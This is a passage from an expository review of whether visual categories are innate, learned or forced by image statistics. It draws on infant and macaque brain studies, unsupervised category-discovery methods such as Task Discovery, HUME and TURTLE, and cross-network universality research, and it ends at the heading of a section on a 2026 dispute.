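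The division was strong in the human inferior temporal cortex but weak in early visual areas. Simple measures of colour, outline and local edges did not reproduce the clusters, so low-level features alone did not explain them. The species agreed least on pictures of an aubergine and the back of a human head, the only two pictures that people described as ambiguous.

The two species agreed more within the animate group (a correlation of 0.51) than within the inanimate group (0.20). This may be partly because the animate group contained distinct clusters of faces and bodies. The researchers also chose many pictures of faces and bodies, and a different set might have brought out other divisions. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* (Mur, Meys and colleagues, 2013) found that pictures with similar activity patterns in the inferior temporal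 cortex also tend to look similar to people, but that people's judgements contain some structure that the patterns lack.

### Categories in the brains of two-month-olds

Two-month-old infants have had far less time than adult monkeys to learn from what they see, and their vision is still blurry, with poor colour. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of awake infants as they looked at pictures. The final analysis included 101 infants aged about two months, 44 aged about nine months, and 17 adults. The pictures came from 12 categories, including cats, trees, towels and shopping trolleys, with three pictures in each.

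In two-month-old infants, pictures of the same kind of thing already produced similar patterns of activity in the ventral visual cortex, which includes areas adults use to recognise objects. The patterns also separated animate from inanimate things. This remained true after the researchers allowed for size, elongation, colour and compactness, though other visual features could still have contributed. The patterns' correlation with the animate-inanimate division rose from 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. Infants' looking behaviour does not reveal this division until about ten months.

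At every age, brain patterns for the rubber duck grouped with those for animals, so the researchers counted it as animate in their analysis. This fits the idea that the division depends on appearance rather than on knowledge of living things. The researchers had chosen the pictures partly for the strong, easily separated responses they produced in adult brains. The categories that infants showed were therefore among those most likely to look adult-like, and a wider set of pictures might give a less clear-cut result.

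The researchers also compared the infants with AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. A trained version matched the infants' similarity structure better than an untrained one, and training without labels gave similar results. A learner can therefore get categories like the infants' from images, but this doesn't show that the infants did. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether two months of seeing was enough or whether part of the structure is present at birth.

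### Monkeys that grew up without faces

The most direct way to separate experience from inheritance is to control what an animal sees from birth. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) raised three macaques without letting them see faces. Their caretakers wore welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys. The animals had toys, company and frequent play, and saw plenty of hands.

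Macaques raised normally develop face patches, brain areas that respond more to faces than to objects, over their first five or six months. In the monkeys raised without seeing faces, these patches were weak, inconsistent or missing. But they had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places, and their hand patches were larger than normal on average. When a picture contained both faces and hands, they looked more at the hands, while the four monkeys raised normally looked more at the faces.

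Arcaro's team attributes this to a map of the visual field that the brain has at birth. One part of the inferior temporal cortex responds mainly to the centre of gaze, and another mainly to the surroundings. Monkeys learn to look straight at faces because faces matter to them, so the area for central vision gets a lot of practice with faces. Scenes fill the surroundings, and the areas that respond to them develop elsewhere. On this account, monkeys inherit the map and general rules of learning, and learn the categories from experience. Arcaro, Schade and Livingstone (2019), in *Universal Mechanisms and the Development of the Face Network*, argue that the brain needs no developmental programme specific to faces.

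The main objection is that the monkeys may have been born with a face area that withered from lack of use. Arcaro and colleagues reply that nobody has found such an area at birth, and that a predisposition which disappears without experience is hard to tell apart from learning. Their later review, *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, reports that the monkeys' face areas never became as strong as normal, even after the monkeys began to see faces. This could mean that face areas must develop during an early period, but it doesn't show what was there at birth.

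Other evidence supports an inborn preference for faces. The review *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that had seen no faces for several months but still preferred them to other things, and similar work on rhesus macaques only three weeks old. Arcaro's team points out that the preference was not statistically significant in the Japanese macaques that had seen no faces. But the team's own monkeys saw no pictures of faces until they were 90 days old, so the team could have missed an early preference that had already faded.

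These monkeys may still have been able to recognise a face as a face despite the missing patches, since they later joined groups of other young monkeys and got along normally. Even if the category depends on seeing faces, it could still be forced. Almost any good learner might form it from images that contain faces, but have no reason to otherwise.

### People born blind

Studies of people born blind suggest that category areas can develop without sight. Ptito, Matteau and colleagues (2012), in *Crossmodal Recruitment of the Ventral Visual Stream in Congenital Blindness*, trained participants to recognise shapes through a device that stimulates the tongue. After four days of training, the task activated large parts of their ventral visual areas, including the inferior temporal cortex. *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* reports that sounds conveying the shapes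 of faces activated parts of the face network in people with no visual experience.

The match with sighted people is not exact. In *Early visual experience and the recognition of basic facial expressions*, people who had been blind from an early age identified expressions by touching masks. This activated some areas at the back of the brain that did not respond in sighted people, whether they touched the masks or looked at faces.

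These results are hard to reconcile with the account based on looking, because people born blind never look at faces. Inherited connections to the rest of the brain may instead make certain areas suitable for certain kinds of information, whichever sense it comes from. O'Doherty's team cites evidence that some of these connections are present in early infancy. But blind people have plenty of experience of faces, including their own, through touch. The monkeys in Arcaro's study could presumably feel their own faces too, so it is unclear why they lacked normal face patches.

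### Whether the images would be enough

Inherited categories may suit only one kind of animal, as the meerkats' alarm categories do, so it helps to test learners with no primate ancestors. One network in Zhang's study, DINO, learned from photographs without labels. A simple classifier using DINO's representations could sort more than 90% of new pictures correctly under the main rules. Telling animals from objects easily therefore doesn't require an inherited primate brain.

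A network can even develop a category from pictures of other things. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every picture containing a face from AlexNet's training set. The network still developed parts that responded selectively to faces, although they were less specialised than usual. It was not significantly worse at categorising faces or telling them apart. Features learned from other objects apparently provided much of the information needed for these tasks.

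But AlexNet was trained on labels that people had chosen, and the classifier that sorted DINO's representations had to learn "animate" and "inanimate" from labelled examples. These networks show that images contain the information for some human categories, but not that a learner would choose those categories over all the others that the same images allow.

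## Computer searches for categories in unlabelled images

Some researchers test whether a learner would reach human categories without being taught them. They keep the images fixed and have a computer search the possible labellings for ones that do well on a test that makes no reference to people. If human categories are forced, searches from many different starting points should end at or near them.

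The outcome of these searches depends heavily on the test. Two projects at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, used different tests and got seemingly conflicting results. One found many labellings that networks learn easily but people can't make sense of, while the other found that the best-scoring labelling was almost the same as the human one.

### The agreement score

Researchers usually check what a network has learned by measuring its accuracy on new images, but an arbitrary labelling of the training images doesn't provide correct labels for new ones. In *Task Discovery*, Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022) instead trained two networks on the same labelled images, starting from different random weights, and measured the fraction of new images to which both networks gave the same label. This fraction is the *agreement score*. If there are two equally common labels and the networks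 have learned nothing in common, they will agree about half the time.

The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of thing: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The researchers used 45,000 photographs for training and 5,000 for the comparison. They made twenty human labellings by putting five of the ten kinds in one class and five in the other, and twenty random labellings by assigning each photograph to a class at random. The networks could memorise both types of labelling perfectly, but on new photographs the agreement score was around 0.85 for the human labellings and close to 0.5 for the random ones. Human labellings also scored clearly higher with two other network designs. The gap appeared even when the two networks differed only because of tiny variations in how the graphics chip ran the calculations.

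The random labellings are a fair sample of all possible labellings, so almost none of the ways to divide these photographs in two can be extended to new photographs. The need to generalise therefore rules out nearly all of them, which is a point in favour of forced categories.

But the human labellings in this test usually don't match categories people use. A typical one might group cats, ships, frogs, trucks and deer together. CIFAR-10 has six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, so no split into five and five separates animals from vehicles. The high scores show that networks can generalise the ten kinds to new photographs however they are grouped. Zhang's monkeys had more trouble with such groupings than with rules like "animate or inanimate".

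A high agreement score means only that there is a stable way to continue the labelling, which may not be the way a person would continue it. Atanov's team proved that if pairs of networks agree on 85% of new images on average, the networks would average at least 85% correct when scored against some labelling of those images. That labelling gives each image the label that most networks choose for it.

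### Labellings that networks learn and people don't

Atanov and colleagues then searched for other labellings with high scores. One network labels the training images, and two fresh networks train briefly on those labels. The program measures how well the two agree on images they were not trained on, adjusts the labelling network slightly to raise the agreement, and repeats. Without a constraint, this kind of search tends to return the same few labellings, so the researchers added a penalty for similarity. They measured the similarity of two labellings as the share of images given the same label in both, after swapping the two class names if that raises the share, so the lowest possible value is 0.5.

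The search produced 32 labellings with an average similarity of 0.51, so knowing how one classifies a photograph is almost no help in predicting how another does. Their agreement scores were about as high as those of the human labellings. The set-up determined the number of labellings. The proposing network encoded each image as 32 numbers, and training encouraged every flat cut through that 32-dimensional space to give a learnable labelling. The researchers took 32 cuts at right angles to one another, but could have taken many more.

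Some of the labellings followed colour, such as one that put photographs with blue sky or water in one class and orange photographs in the other. Other labellings had no pattern that a person could easily see. Visitors to the *Task Discovery* website can try to guess the rule behind several of these, which have agreement scores of around 0.88.

A labelling can be learnable without being found by a search. The researchers took an untrained network with random weights, sorted the photographs by its output, and split the list in half. New networks trained on the resulting labels also reached an agreement score of about 0.85, although the division has no conceivable use. But the network that produced the labels had the same design as the networks that learned them, so the result may reflect that design more than the photographs. Labellings from different random networks also had an average similarity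 of 0.68, higher than that among the 32.

The team also invented a simple rule to show that a network can learn a distinction people are unlikely to notice. They chose one pixel at a fixed position and labelled each photograph by whether that pixel's green value was above a threshold, set so that half the photographs fell on each side. The agreement score was about 0.98, and a network trained on these labels classified 96% of new photographs correctly. Replacing all the other pixels with random noise barely changed its accuracy, while randomising only the chosen pixel reduced it to 50%, so the network had learned the actual rule. A person comparing examples from the two classes would probably see no difference between them.

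The green pixel rule is still a poor category, because someone who knows that one pixel is green can guess little about the image except the colour of nearby pixels. Category utility would penalise the rule for this, but the agreement score does not. *Task Discovery* therefore shows that learnability alone does not single out human categories, but it leaves open whether learnability and usefulness together would.

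### What networks prefer when two labellings fit

Atanov and colleagues also trained networks only on photographs where a human labelling and a discovered labelling agreed, then tested them on photographs where the two disagreed. The networks could follow either labelling, just as a learner who has seen only brown dogs could take them as examples of "dog" or of "brown animal".

When the researchers divided the photographs at random, networks gave the human label to 81% of the new ones. After the rigged training, this fell to 17%, and the other 83% got the label from the discovered labelling. Across many pairs of labellings, the networks tended to follow the one with the higher agreement score when the difference was clear. They did not particularly favour the human division, even though it fitted every training photograph.

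The search also missed most of the human labellings. For each one, *Task Discovery* reports the closest match among all the labellings the proposing network could produce, and most of these matches were fairly poor. This doesn't mean that human labellings are harder to learn, because the search was not exhaustive and they are a small part of a large set.

More labellings resembling human categories appeared when the researchers gave the proposing network representations from SimCLR instead of raw pixels. SimCLR is a self-supervised method that uses cropped and recoloured copies of photographs. One of the new labellings grouped vehicles together despite their different backgrounds, and the human labellings had noticeably closer matches. The engineers' choice of alterations had introduced a different inductive bias, although the photographs were the same.

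The agreement scores also depended on the design of the network. ResNet-18 scans an image with small filters, while another network in the study has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. The scores of these two designs had a correlation of 0.8 across the human labellings alone, but 0.17 when the researchers included the labellings they had found with ResNet-18. Many of the discovered labellings were apparently easy only for the kind of network that produced them.

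### HUME and the use of two representations

This suggests a stricter test, in which a labelling must be easy to recover from the representations of more than one kind of network. Gadetsky and Brbić (2023), in *The Pursuit of Human Labeling*, based a search called HUME on this test. They reasoned that a human labelling should be easy to recover from any good network's representation, but that a labelling based on one network's quirks should be hard to recover from another's.

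A labelling counted as easy if a *linear classifier* could learn it. For each class, such a classifier multiplies each number in a representation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It then chooses the class with the highest total. It can draw only flat boundaries between classes, so it succeeds only if the representation already separates the classes that way.

HUME uses two fixed representations of the photographs, the first from a network trained without labels on the collection itself and the second from a large network trained on other data. To sort photographs into ten classes, HUME starts with ten random directions in the first representation and assigns each photograph to the closest one. Any labelling made this way is easy to learn from the first representation. HUME then trains a linear classifier on the second representation, using the new labels for some of the photographs,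 and measures its error on others. It shifts the ten directions slightly to reduce the error and repeats this process 1,000 times.

The quantity it tries to make as small as possible is

error(τ) − η × H(τ)

where τ is the labelling, error(τ) is the classifier's error on the photographs it did not train on, and H(τ) measures how evenly the labelling spreads the photographs over the classes. The number η sets how much evenness counts. Without that term, the best solution would be to put every photograph in one class, which is easy to learn in any representation. No human label enters the formula.

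Gadetsky and Brbić ran the search from 100 random starting points and compared the labellings it produced with the human one. On CIFAR-10, a labelling's error had a correlation of 0.93 with its distance from the human labelling, and the labellings with the lowest error were almost the same as the human one. The correlation covers only labellings that the search produced, all of them easy in the first representation.

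HUME's classes have no names, so researchers score them by pairing each one with a different human class, choosing the pairs that match the most photographs. The percentage of photographs that match is the *clustering accuracy*. With ten classes of equal size, a random labelling would score about 10%. The table compares HUME with a linear classifier trained on HUME's first representation with the human labels.

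| Collection | Classes | Correlation of error with distance from human labels | Accuracy of HUME | Accuracy of classifier trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.93 | 88.4% | 89.5% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 0.90 | 90.8% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-100, broad classes | 20 | 0.47 | 55.5% | 72.5% |

HUME did better than the classifier trained on human labels on STL-10, another set of everyday photographs, but HUME also had the second representation to guide it, so the comparison is not quite fair. It did much worse on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100. Gadetsky and Brbić attribute this to a weak first representation, since even the classifier trained on human labels reached only 72.5%.

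### Why the two results are compatible

*Task Discovery* looked for labellings that a network can learn from raw pixels, and there are a great many of them. HUME looked for labellings that remain easy to learn after two other networks have turned the pixels into representations. Those networks lose some of the information in a photograph and make some of it harder to extract, so there should be far fewer of these labellings.

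The green pixel rule is an example. A network trained to give similar representations to different crops of a photograph gains little by recording the colour at one fixed position, because cropping changes what is there. The rule is easy to learn from pixels, but a linear classifier would probably fail to recover it from the network's representations. Training on recoloured copies would similarly weaken the division into blue and orange photographs, but a dog is usually still recognisable after cropping and recolouring.

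This explanation also shows a weakness in HUME's test. A labelling could survive in both representations because engineers trained both networks to ignore the same alterations. HUME also doesn't count the labellings that survive. It shows that labellings closer to the human one tend to score better, but its search could have missed a quite different labelling that scores equally well.

### The number of classes

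HUME must be given the number of classes in advance, and roughly how evenly the photographs are divided among them. The number of classes narrows the search considerably. Suppose that a representation gathers the photographs into ten well-separated clumps. Each of the 511 ways of sorting those clumps into two groups will probably also be easy to learn, so a search for two classes would have hundreds of good answers. Specifying ten classes would leave one obvious answer, and so it sets the level of the categories, much as the similarity threshold did for the boxer, poodle, cat and chair.

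People have sorted the photographs in CIFAR-100 into 100 narrow classes and also into 20 broad ones, so the two levels can be compared on the same photographs. *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles* (Baydar and Akbas, 2025) reports searches for both. Its method, ICCE, trains fifty small classifiers to give the same label to a photograph and its near neighbours in a representation, then combines their results. ICCE reached 88.1% accuracy for the 100 narrow classes but only 74.2% for the 20 broad ones, although guessing is five times as likely to be right with 20 classes.

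One of the broad classes, outdoor scenes, combines clouds, forests, mountains and the sea. These don't look much alike, so there is no visual basis for the search to group them. Baydar and Akbas also tried replacing the near neighbours with photographs from the same human class, without telling the program which class it was. Accuracy rose from 71% to 97% for the broad classes, but only from 88% to 92% for the narrow ones. The representation could therefore support the broad human classes, but similarity alone did not show which photographs belonged together. Visual similarity comes much closer to forcing the narrow classes than the broad ones, at least in this collection.

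### Human labels hidden in the representations

A search without labels can still get human categories from the networks it relies on. Gadetsky and Brbić tried three networks for HUME's second representation. BiT had trained on ImageNet photographs labelled by people, CLIP on photographs with captions, and DINOv2 on 142 million photographs without labels or captions. DINOv2 scored highest on CIFAR-10, with 88.4% against 88.2% for CLIP and 85.9% for BiT, though it should have scored lowest if human labels were responsible for the result.

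Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić (2024), in *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer*, extended the approach and explained part of why it works. They studied a simplified version of the search with two classes, one representation and no separate test images. In that case, the error cannot fall below a quantity proportional to 1/margin², where the *margin* is the distance between the classifier's boundary and the nearest images on either side. A search for low error therefore favours labellings with a wide empty gap between the classes. Such gaps resemble the plain breaks in nature that Berlin thought anyone would notice.

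Their new method, TURTLE, looks for wide margins in several representations at once. With CLIP and DINOv2, it sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes with 72.9% accuracy, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. HUME had reached 51.1% with a smaller first network. Across 26 collections, TURTLE using only CLIP's representation was on average about as accurate as CLIP given descriptions of the classes.

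Gadetsky and colleagues also used the 26 collections to test HUME's central claim more broadly. For each collection, they produced 50 labellings with different settings and measured how well a linear classifier generalised from each. The correlation between this score and agreement with human labels averaged 0.61. The human labelling therefore tends to be among the easier ones to learn, but the relationship is looser than on CIFAR-10, where the correlation was 0.93.

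TURTLE's results varied widely between collections. Using a smaller version of CLIP with DINOv2, it matched the human classes for 99.7% of flower photographs and 90.9% of cat and dog photographs, but only 32.6% of car photographs and 25.3% of aircraft photographs, where the classes were models. This is roughly what Boyd's account predicts, since biological causes keep members of a flower species alike, while manufacturers decide where one car model ends and the next begins. Three methods that had descriptions of the classes scored 57 to 62% on the cars, so the descriptions apparently helped separate the models in a way that the images alone did not. The same methods scored below 20% on the aircraft, though, so aircraft may just be hard for these networks to tell apart.

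Baydar and Akbas excluded CLIP from their comparison because it was trained on captions. They report that TURTLE scored 69.1% on ImageNet with DINOv2 alone, and ICCE scored 70.4%. Removing the captions lowers TURTLE's score by less than four percentage points. This is strong evidence that the searches can recover most of the human classes without labels or captions.

The choice of photographs can still favour human categories. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to DINOv2 that was trained without labels on a large curated set of web photographs mixed with some from ImageNet. People assembled ImageNet to illustrate a list of categories, so a network trained on it gets many examples of each category and few of the things in between.

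The photographs the program sorts raise the same problem. CIFAR-10 contains cats and dogs but no foxes, and horses and deer but no cows. Some of the gaps between its classes exist because people chose ten kinds of thing and left out the rest. A search for wide margins will find those gaps whether or not they exist in the world. A collection that included everything would be a harder test, since intermediate cases might fill many of the gaps.

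### Animal species from camera traps

Photographs from camera traps, the automatic cameras that ecologists leave outdoors to record passing animals, avoid part of this problem because no photographer decides what to include or how to frame it. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted, 2026) tests whether a program can sort the animals in such photographs by species without being given the number of species.

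The photographs came from 23 projects around the world and showed 30 species of mammal and 30 of bird. Software found each animal and cropped the picture around it, and an ecologist checked the species. In each test, the program sorted 6,000 pictures of either mammals or birds, 200 for each species. It took DINOv3's representation of each picture, reduced it to a point on a flat map that keeps similar pictures close together, and looked for dense groups of points.

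The program found 33 groups of birds and 37 groups of mammals on average, fairly close to the true number of species, 30. Its average *V-measure* was 0.943, where a score of 1 means that every group contains a single species and every species falls in a single group. The program set aside about 1% of the pictures as outliers. If a person then gave each group one species name, 94.6% of the remaining pictures would have the right label. A different grouping method, given the correct number of species, scored only slightly higher, at 0.958.

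This partly answers the objection that HUME and TURTLE must be given the number of classes, but the number still depends on how the program looks for groups. Another method that chooses its own number found around 250 groups of birds and 250 of mammals in the same maps, with a V-measure of only 0.668. The more successful method ignored any group with fewer than 15 pictures, which was a sensible setting for sets with 200 pictures of each species. The map-making step can also exaggerate the separation between groups, and Markoff and colleagues accept that the groups partly reflect the map as well as DINOv3's representation.

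The study also compared DINOv3 with three networks trained with text. Averaged over all the methods, DINOv3 had a V-measure of 0.817 and DINOv2 had 0.769, while the other three scored between 0.597 and 0.652. One of those three, BioCLIP 2, had learned specifically from pictures of living things and their biological classifications. It should have had an advantage if species appeared only because networks had learned their names. The comparison suggests that names are unnecessary, though it doesn't show that text is harmful, because the DINO networks were considerably larger.

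People still helped by choosing 60 species with varied appearances and plenty of photographs, and by labelling the examples used to train the software that found the animals. A species photographed mainly by one project might also be recognisable partly from its background or the type of camera, although cropping the images and mixing the projects reduce this risk. Even so, species are among the strongest candidates for categories forced by what can be seen, given a suitable representation.

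### More than one good clustering

The same animal pictures also support finer divisions. Markoff and colleagues asked for more groups than there were species, up to six times as many, and found that some species split by age, sex or coat. A program can therefore correctly find "deer" at one setting and "young deer" at another. These categories are nested, like "dog" and "poodle", and the images don't determine which level a viewer should name first.

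Not every alternative clustering is a good one. ICCE's fifty classifiers often divided the same photographs differently, despite using the same representation and training method. For the weaker versions of the method, combining the fifty answers brought the result much closer to the human labels. On 100 ImageNet classes, it raised accuracy from about 79% to 88%. For the best version, which already scored 93%, combining them made almost no difference. Baydar and Akbas attribute this to the classifiers making fewer different errors as they improve. Much of the variety among the weaker versions' answers was therefore error, and better versions produced more similar groupings.

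But all fifty classifiers shared a representation that already favoured some divisions over others. *Task Discovery* shows that labellings can vary much more without that shared starting point. Many of its labellings cut across the human classes instead of subdividing them. One separates blue photographs from orange ones, putting some birds with ships and others with horses. A network can learn this colour division from pixels about as reliably as it learns a grouping of the ten human classes, and the colour division would be more useful to someone choosing pictures to match a blue wall.

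## Comparisons of independently trained networks with one another

The searches for categories in unlabelled photographs worked best when they started from a well-trained network's representation, so it matters whether different networks develop similar representations. If networks with different designs, tasks and training photographs develop the same features, those features must come from something the networks share. That could be the structure of the visual world or the choices people made in taking the photographs and setting the tasks.

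### Early evidence

In *Convergent Learning* (2016), Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues trained several networks of the same design on the same photographs, starting from different random weights. They matched each unit, which produces one of the numbers in a representation, with the unit in another network whose activity correlated with it most closely. Some units had close counterparts in the other networks, but others had none. Sometimes several units in one network together encoded what a single unit encoded in another.

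*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes another early method, model stitching. Researchers attach the first layers of one network to the last layers of another, train only a simple connection between them, and check whether the combination still works. In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi found that this worked with a network trained on ImageNet and one trained on photographs of places. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones.

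*Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Chris Olah and colleagues, used the name universality for the idea that similar features form in networks with different designs and tasks. It presented this as a speculative claim, supported by a few examples such as curve detectors found in several networks. If the claim held strictly, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. But curves are low-level features, and networks could share all their low-level features while sorting objects quite differently.

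### Dimensions shared by 162 networks

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested universality on a much larger scale and also asked what the shared features were. They compared 162 vision networks on 22,248 photographs from the THINGS database, 12 for each of 1,854 everyday categories. For each network, they took every photograph's representation from the second-to-last layer and converted the distance between each pair of representations into a similarity between 0 and 1.

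Next, they summarised each network's table of similarities with 50 dimensions. Every photograph has a score of zero or more on each dimension. Multiplying two photographs' scores on each dimension and adding up the products should give a number close to their similarity in the table. Suppose a network had only two dimensions, one for animals and one for brown things. If a boxer scores 0.8 and 0.3 on them, a terrier 0.9 and 0.1, and a chair 0 and 0.5, the predicted similarity of the two dogs is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.75. For the boxer and the chair, it is only 0.15. The program finds the scores but doesn't name the dimensions, so people have to work out what the high-scoring photographs on each one have in common.

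Two networks have a dimension in common if the same photographs score highly on it in both. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the scores of photograph *i* on a dimension from each network, the agreement between the dimensions is

(Σ *aᵢbᵢ*)² / (Σ *aᵢ*² × Σ *bᵢ*²)

For example, a boxer and a poodle might score 1 on a dimension in one network, while a cat and a chair score 0. If all three animals score 1 on a dimension in another network and the chair scores 0, the agreement is 2² / (2 × 3), or about 0.67.

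A program matches each dimension with at most one dimension in another network, choosing the pairing with the highest total agreement. A dimension's *universality* is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 networks. Even unrelated dimensions overlap a little, because no score is negative. The researchers estimated this chance overlap by shuffling the photographs and corrected for it, so a universality near 0 means the agreement is no better than chance.

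The 162 networks had 8,100 dimensions in total, with universality scores from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same network had a median agreement of 0.84, so the highest score was 64% of a realistic maximum. Because the score is an average, 0.54 could mean a close match in about two thirds of the networks or a moderate match in all of them. Most networks (80%) had at least one dimension in the top quarter for universality and at least one in the bottom quarter.

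These results did not depend much on the choice of photographs or networks. The researchers repeated the analysis with ObjectNet, a collection of objects photographed in cluttered rooms and from unusual angles, and the ranking of networks by average universality correlated at 0.81 with the original. A random fifth of the networks gave almost the same ranking as the full set. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks scored close to zero.

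### What the shared dimensions capture

To interpret the dimensions, Mahner's team showed online participants the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 representative dimensions and asked whether the photographs shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. The majority answer was "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. Among the most universal, 80% had a shared concept, such as food or animals, with or without a shared appearance. The proportion with only a shared appearance, such as a colour, was about the same at every level of universality.

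Universal dimensions also tended to follow the 1,854 object categories. Differences between categories made up about 78% of the variation in photographs' scores for the most universal tenth of dimensions and 29% for the least universal tenth. Random scores would give about 8%, so even the least universal dimensions followed object categories to some extent.

The shared dimensions are some of the best evidence that efficient learners converge on concepts as well as edges and colours, but they are only part of what a network encodes. Removing a model-specific dimension impaired reconstruction of the network's similarity structure about as much as removing a universal one. Two networks can therefore share a "food" dimension and still differ considerably in how similarly each represents two given photographs.

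A verdict of "neither" also doesn't mean that a dimension is meaningless. In *Task Discovery*, networks easily learned to sort photographs by the colour of a single pixel. The 64 photographs with the greenest pixel in that position would look unrelated to participants. Some model-specific dimensions may likewise follow real regularities that people don't notice, although others may be accidents of training.

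### Architecture, task and data

The researchers also looked for a design choice that would explain universality. They compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one respect, averaging the universality of each network's 50 dimensions.

| What differed | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, with the same task and photographs | 64 | No significant difference |
| Training task, with the same architecture and photographs | 23 | Large, significant difference |
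| Self-supervised method (contrastive methods such as SimCLR, or exercises such as solving jigsaws) | 10 | Contrastive methods higher, but not significantly |
| Learning from images, captions or both | 9 | CLIP lower, but not significantly |
| Size of the labelled training set | 12 | No significant difference |

Universality also had almost no correlation with a network's size or its accuracy on ImageNet. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for it. This is convincing for architecture, where the groups were fairly large and the estimated effect was small. It is less convincing for self-supervised methods and captions, where the estimated effects were large but there were only nine or ten networks, so a real difference could easily have failed to reach statistical significance.

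The training task was the exception. The researchers compared encoders from Taskonomy, a project that trained the same architecture on the same photographs for 25 different tasks. Encoders trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those trained on three-dimensional structure and geometry, then those trained on two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise. Average universality was low in every group, from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set of networks. Akbarinia found a similar order of tasks for human-like colour categories.

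The choice of training photographs can also matter. In one group of four networks, the one trained only on faces had a universality score of 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. A network trained only on faces has no evidence from which to develop dimensions for food or furniture. But seven versions of CLIP trained on different web collections had unusually similar universality, which suggests that one large web collection is about as good as another.

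The lack of a link between universality and accuracy seems to conflict with *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Yu's team grouped vision networks by accuracy on ImageNet and measured how well one network's representation could predict another's. Networks in the more accurate groups predicted one another better. But the two studies use different measures and compare each network with different partners. Yu's team compared accurate networks with one another, while universality is an average over all the other networks, including the weak ones. An accurate network could therefore agree closely with other accurate networks and still have an ordinary universality score.

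### Monkeys, people and shared dimensions

If universal dimensions reflect the visual world rather than the design of networks, they should also appear in animals that see the same world. Mahner's team used each network's dimensions to predict activity in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. Universality correlated with prediction accuracy across networks, at 0.74. Within each network, the more universal half of the dimensions also predicted the activity better than the other half.

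Networks with more universal dimensions also better predicted human choices in an odd-one-out task, with a correlation of 0.76. The more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of choices on average, versus 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. These links remained after the researchers controlled for how closely the dimensions followed object categories, so shared category boundaries do not fully explain them.

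Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, had already found a link between universality and similarity to the human brain using a different measure. They examined more than 200,000 dimensions, each a weighted combination of a network's units. They predicted each dimension's values for 872 photographs from the activity of every other network in the set, one network at a time. The dimension's universality was the median correlation between predicted and actual values across those networks. They measured its similarity to the brain in the same way, using brain scans of eight people looking at the same photographs.

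They did this for three sets of trained networks: 20 that differed only in their random starting weights, 19 with different architectures, and nine with different training tasks. In all three sets, most dimensions were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain, but a few were both highly universal and highly predictable from brain activity. The correlations between universality and similarity to the brain ranged from 0.61 to 0.68, but fell to between 0.29 and 0.40 after the researchers controlled for how much of a network's activity each dimension explained. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions barely changed its overall similarity to the brain.

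Chen and Bonner also tested 20 untrained networks, and some of their dimensions were highly universal too. Statistical regularities in photographs produce similar patterns even after random filtering, so agreement between networks doesn't prove they have learned anything. However, the dimensions shared by trained networks were much more similar to brain activity than those shared by untrained ones, so training did add something that people also have. Mahner's untrained networks scored near zero, possibly because Mahner's measure requires a single matching dimension, while Chen and Bonner's accepts any weighted combination of units.

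### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis extends universality to networks that never process images. It proposes that networks trained for different purposes and on different data, even different kinds of data, are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same reality, and a network that learned enough from either would discover that reality. The hypothesis resembles the third part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, but is supported mainly by measurements of trained networks.

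Huh and colleagues argue that networks should converge more as they become more capable. The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. If one representation is best, a larger network is also more likely to be able to express it.

They measured convergence by *neighbour overlap*. For each photograph, they found the *k* photographs that each network represents as most similar to it, then calculated the share that both networks have in common. The overlap is the average share over all the photographs. Suppose that *k* is 1 and there are four photographs, and that one network groups things mainly by kind and the other mainly by colour.

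| Photograph | Nearest neighbour by kind | Nearest neighbour by colour |
|---|---|---|
| Brown boxer | White poodle | Brown chair |
| White poodle | Brown boxer | White cat |
| White cat | White poodle | White poodle |
| Brown chair | Brown boxer | Brown boxer |

The networks match on the neighbours of the cat and the chair, so their overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Picking neighbours at random would give an average overlap of one third.

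Huh's team applied this measure to 78 vision networks and found that those able to do more visual tasks agreed more with one another. They then compared vision networks with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The language models couldn't process images, so they compared each image's neighbours in the vision network with its caption's neighbours in the language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision networks.

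### The 2026 dispute

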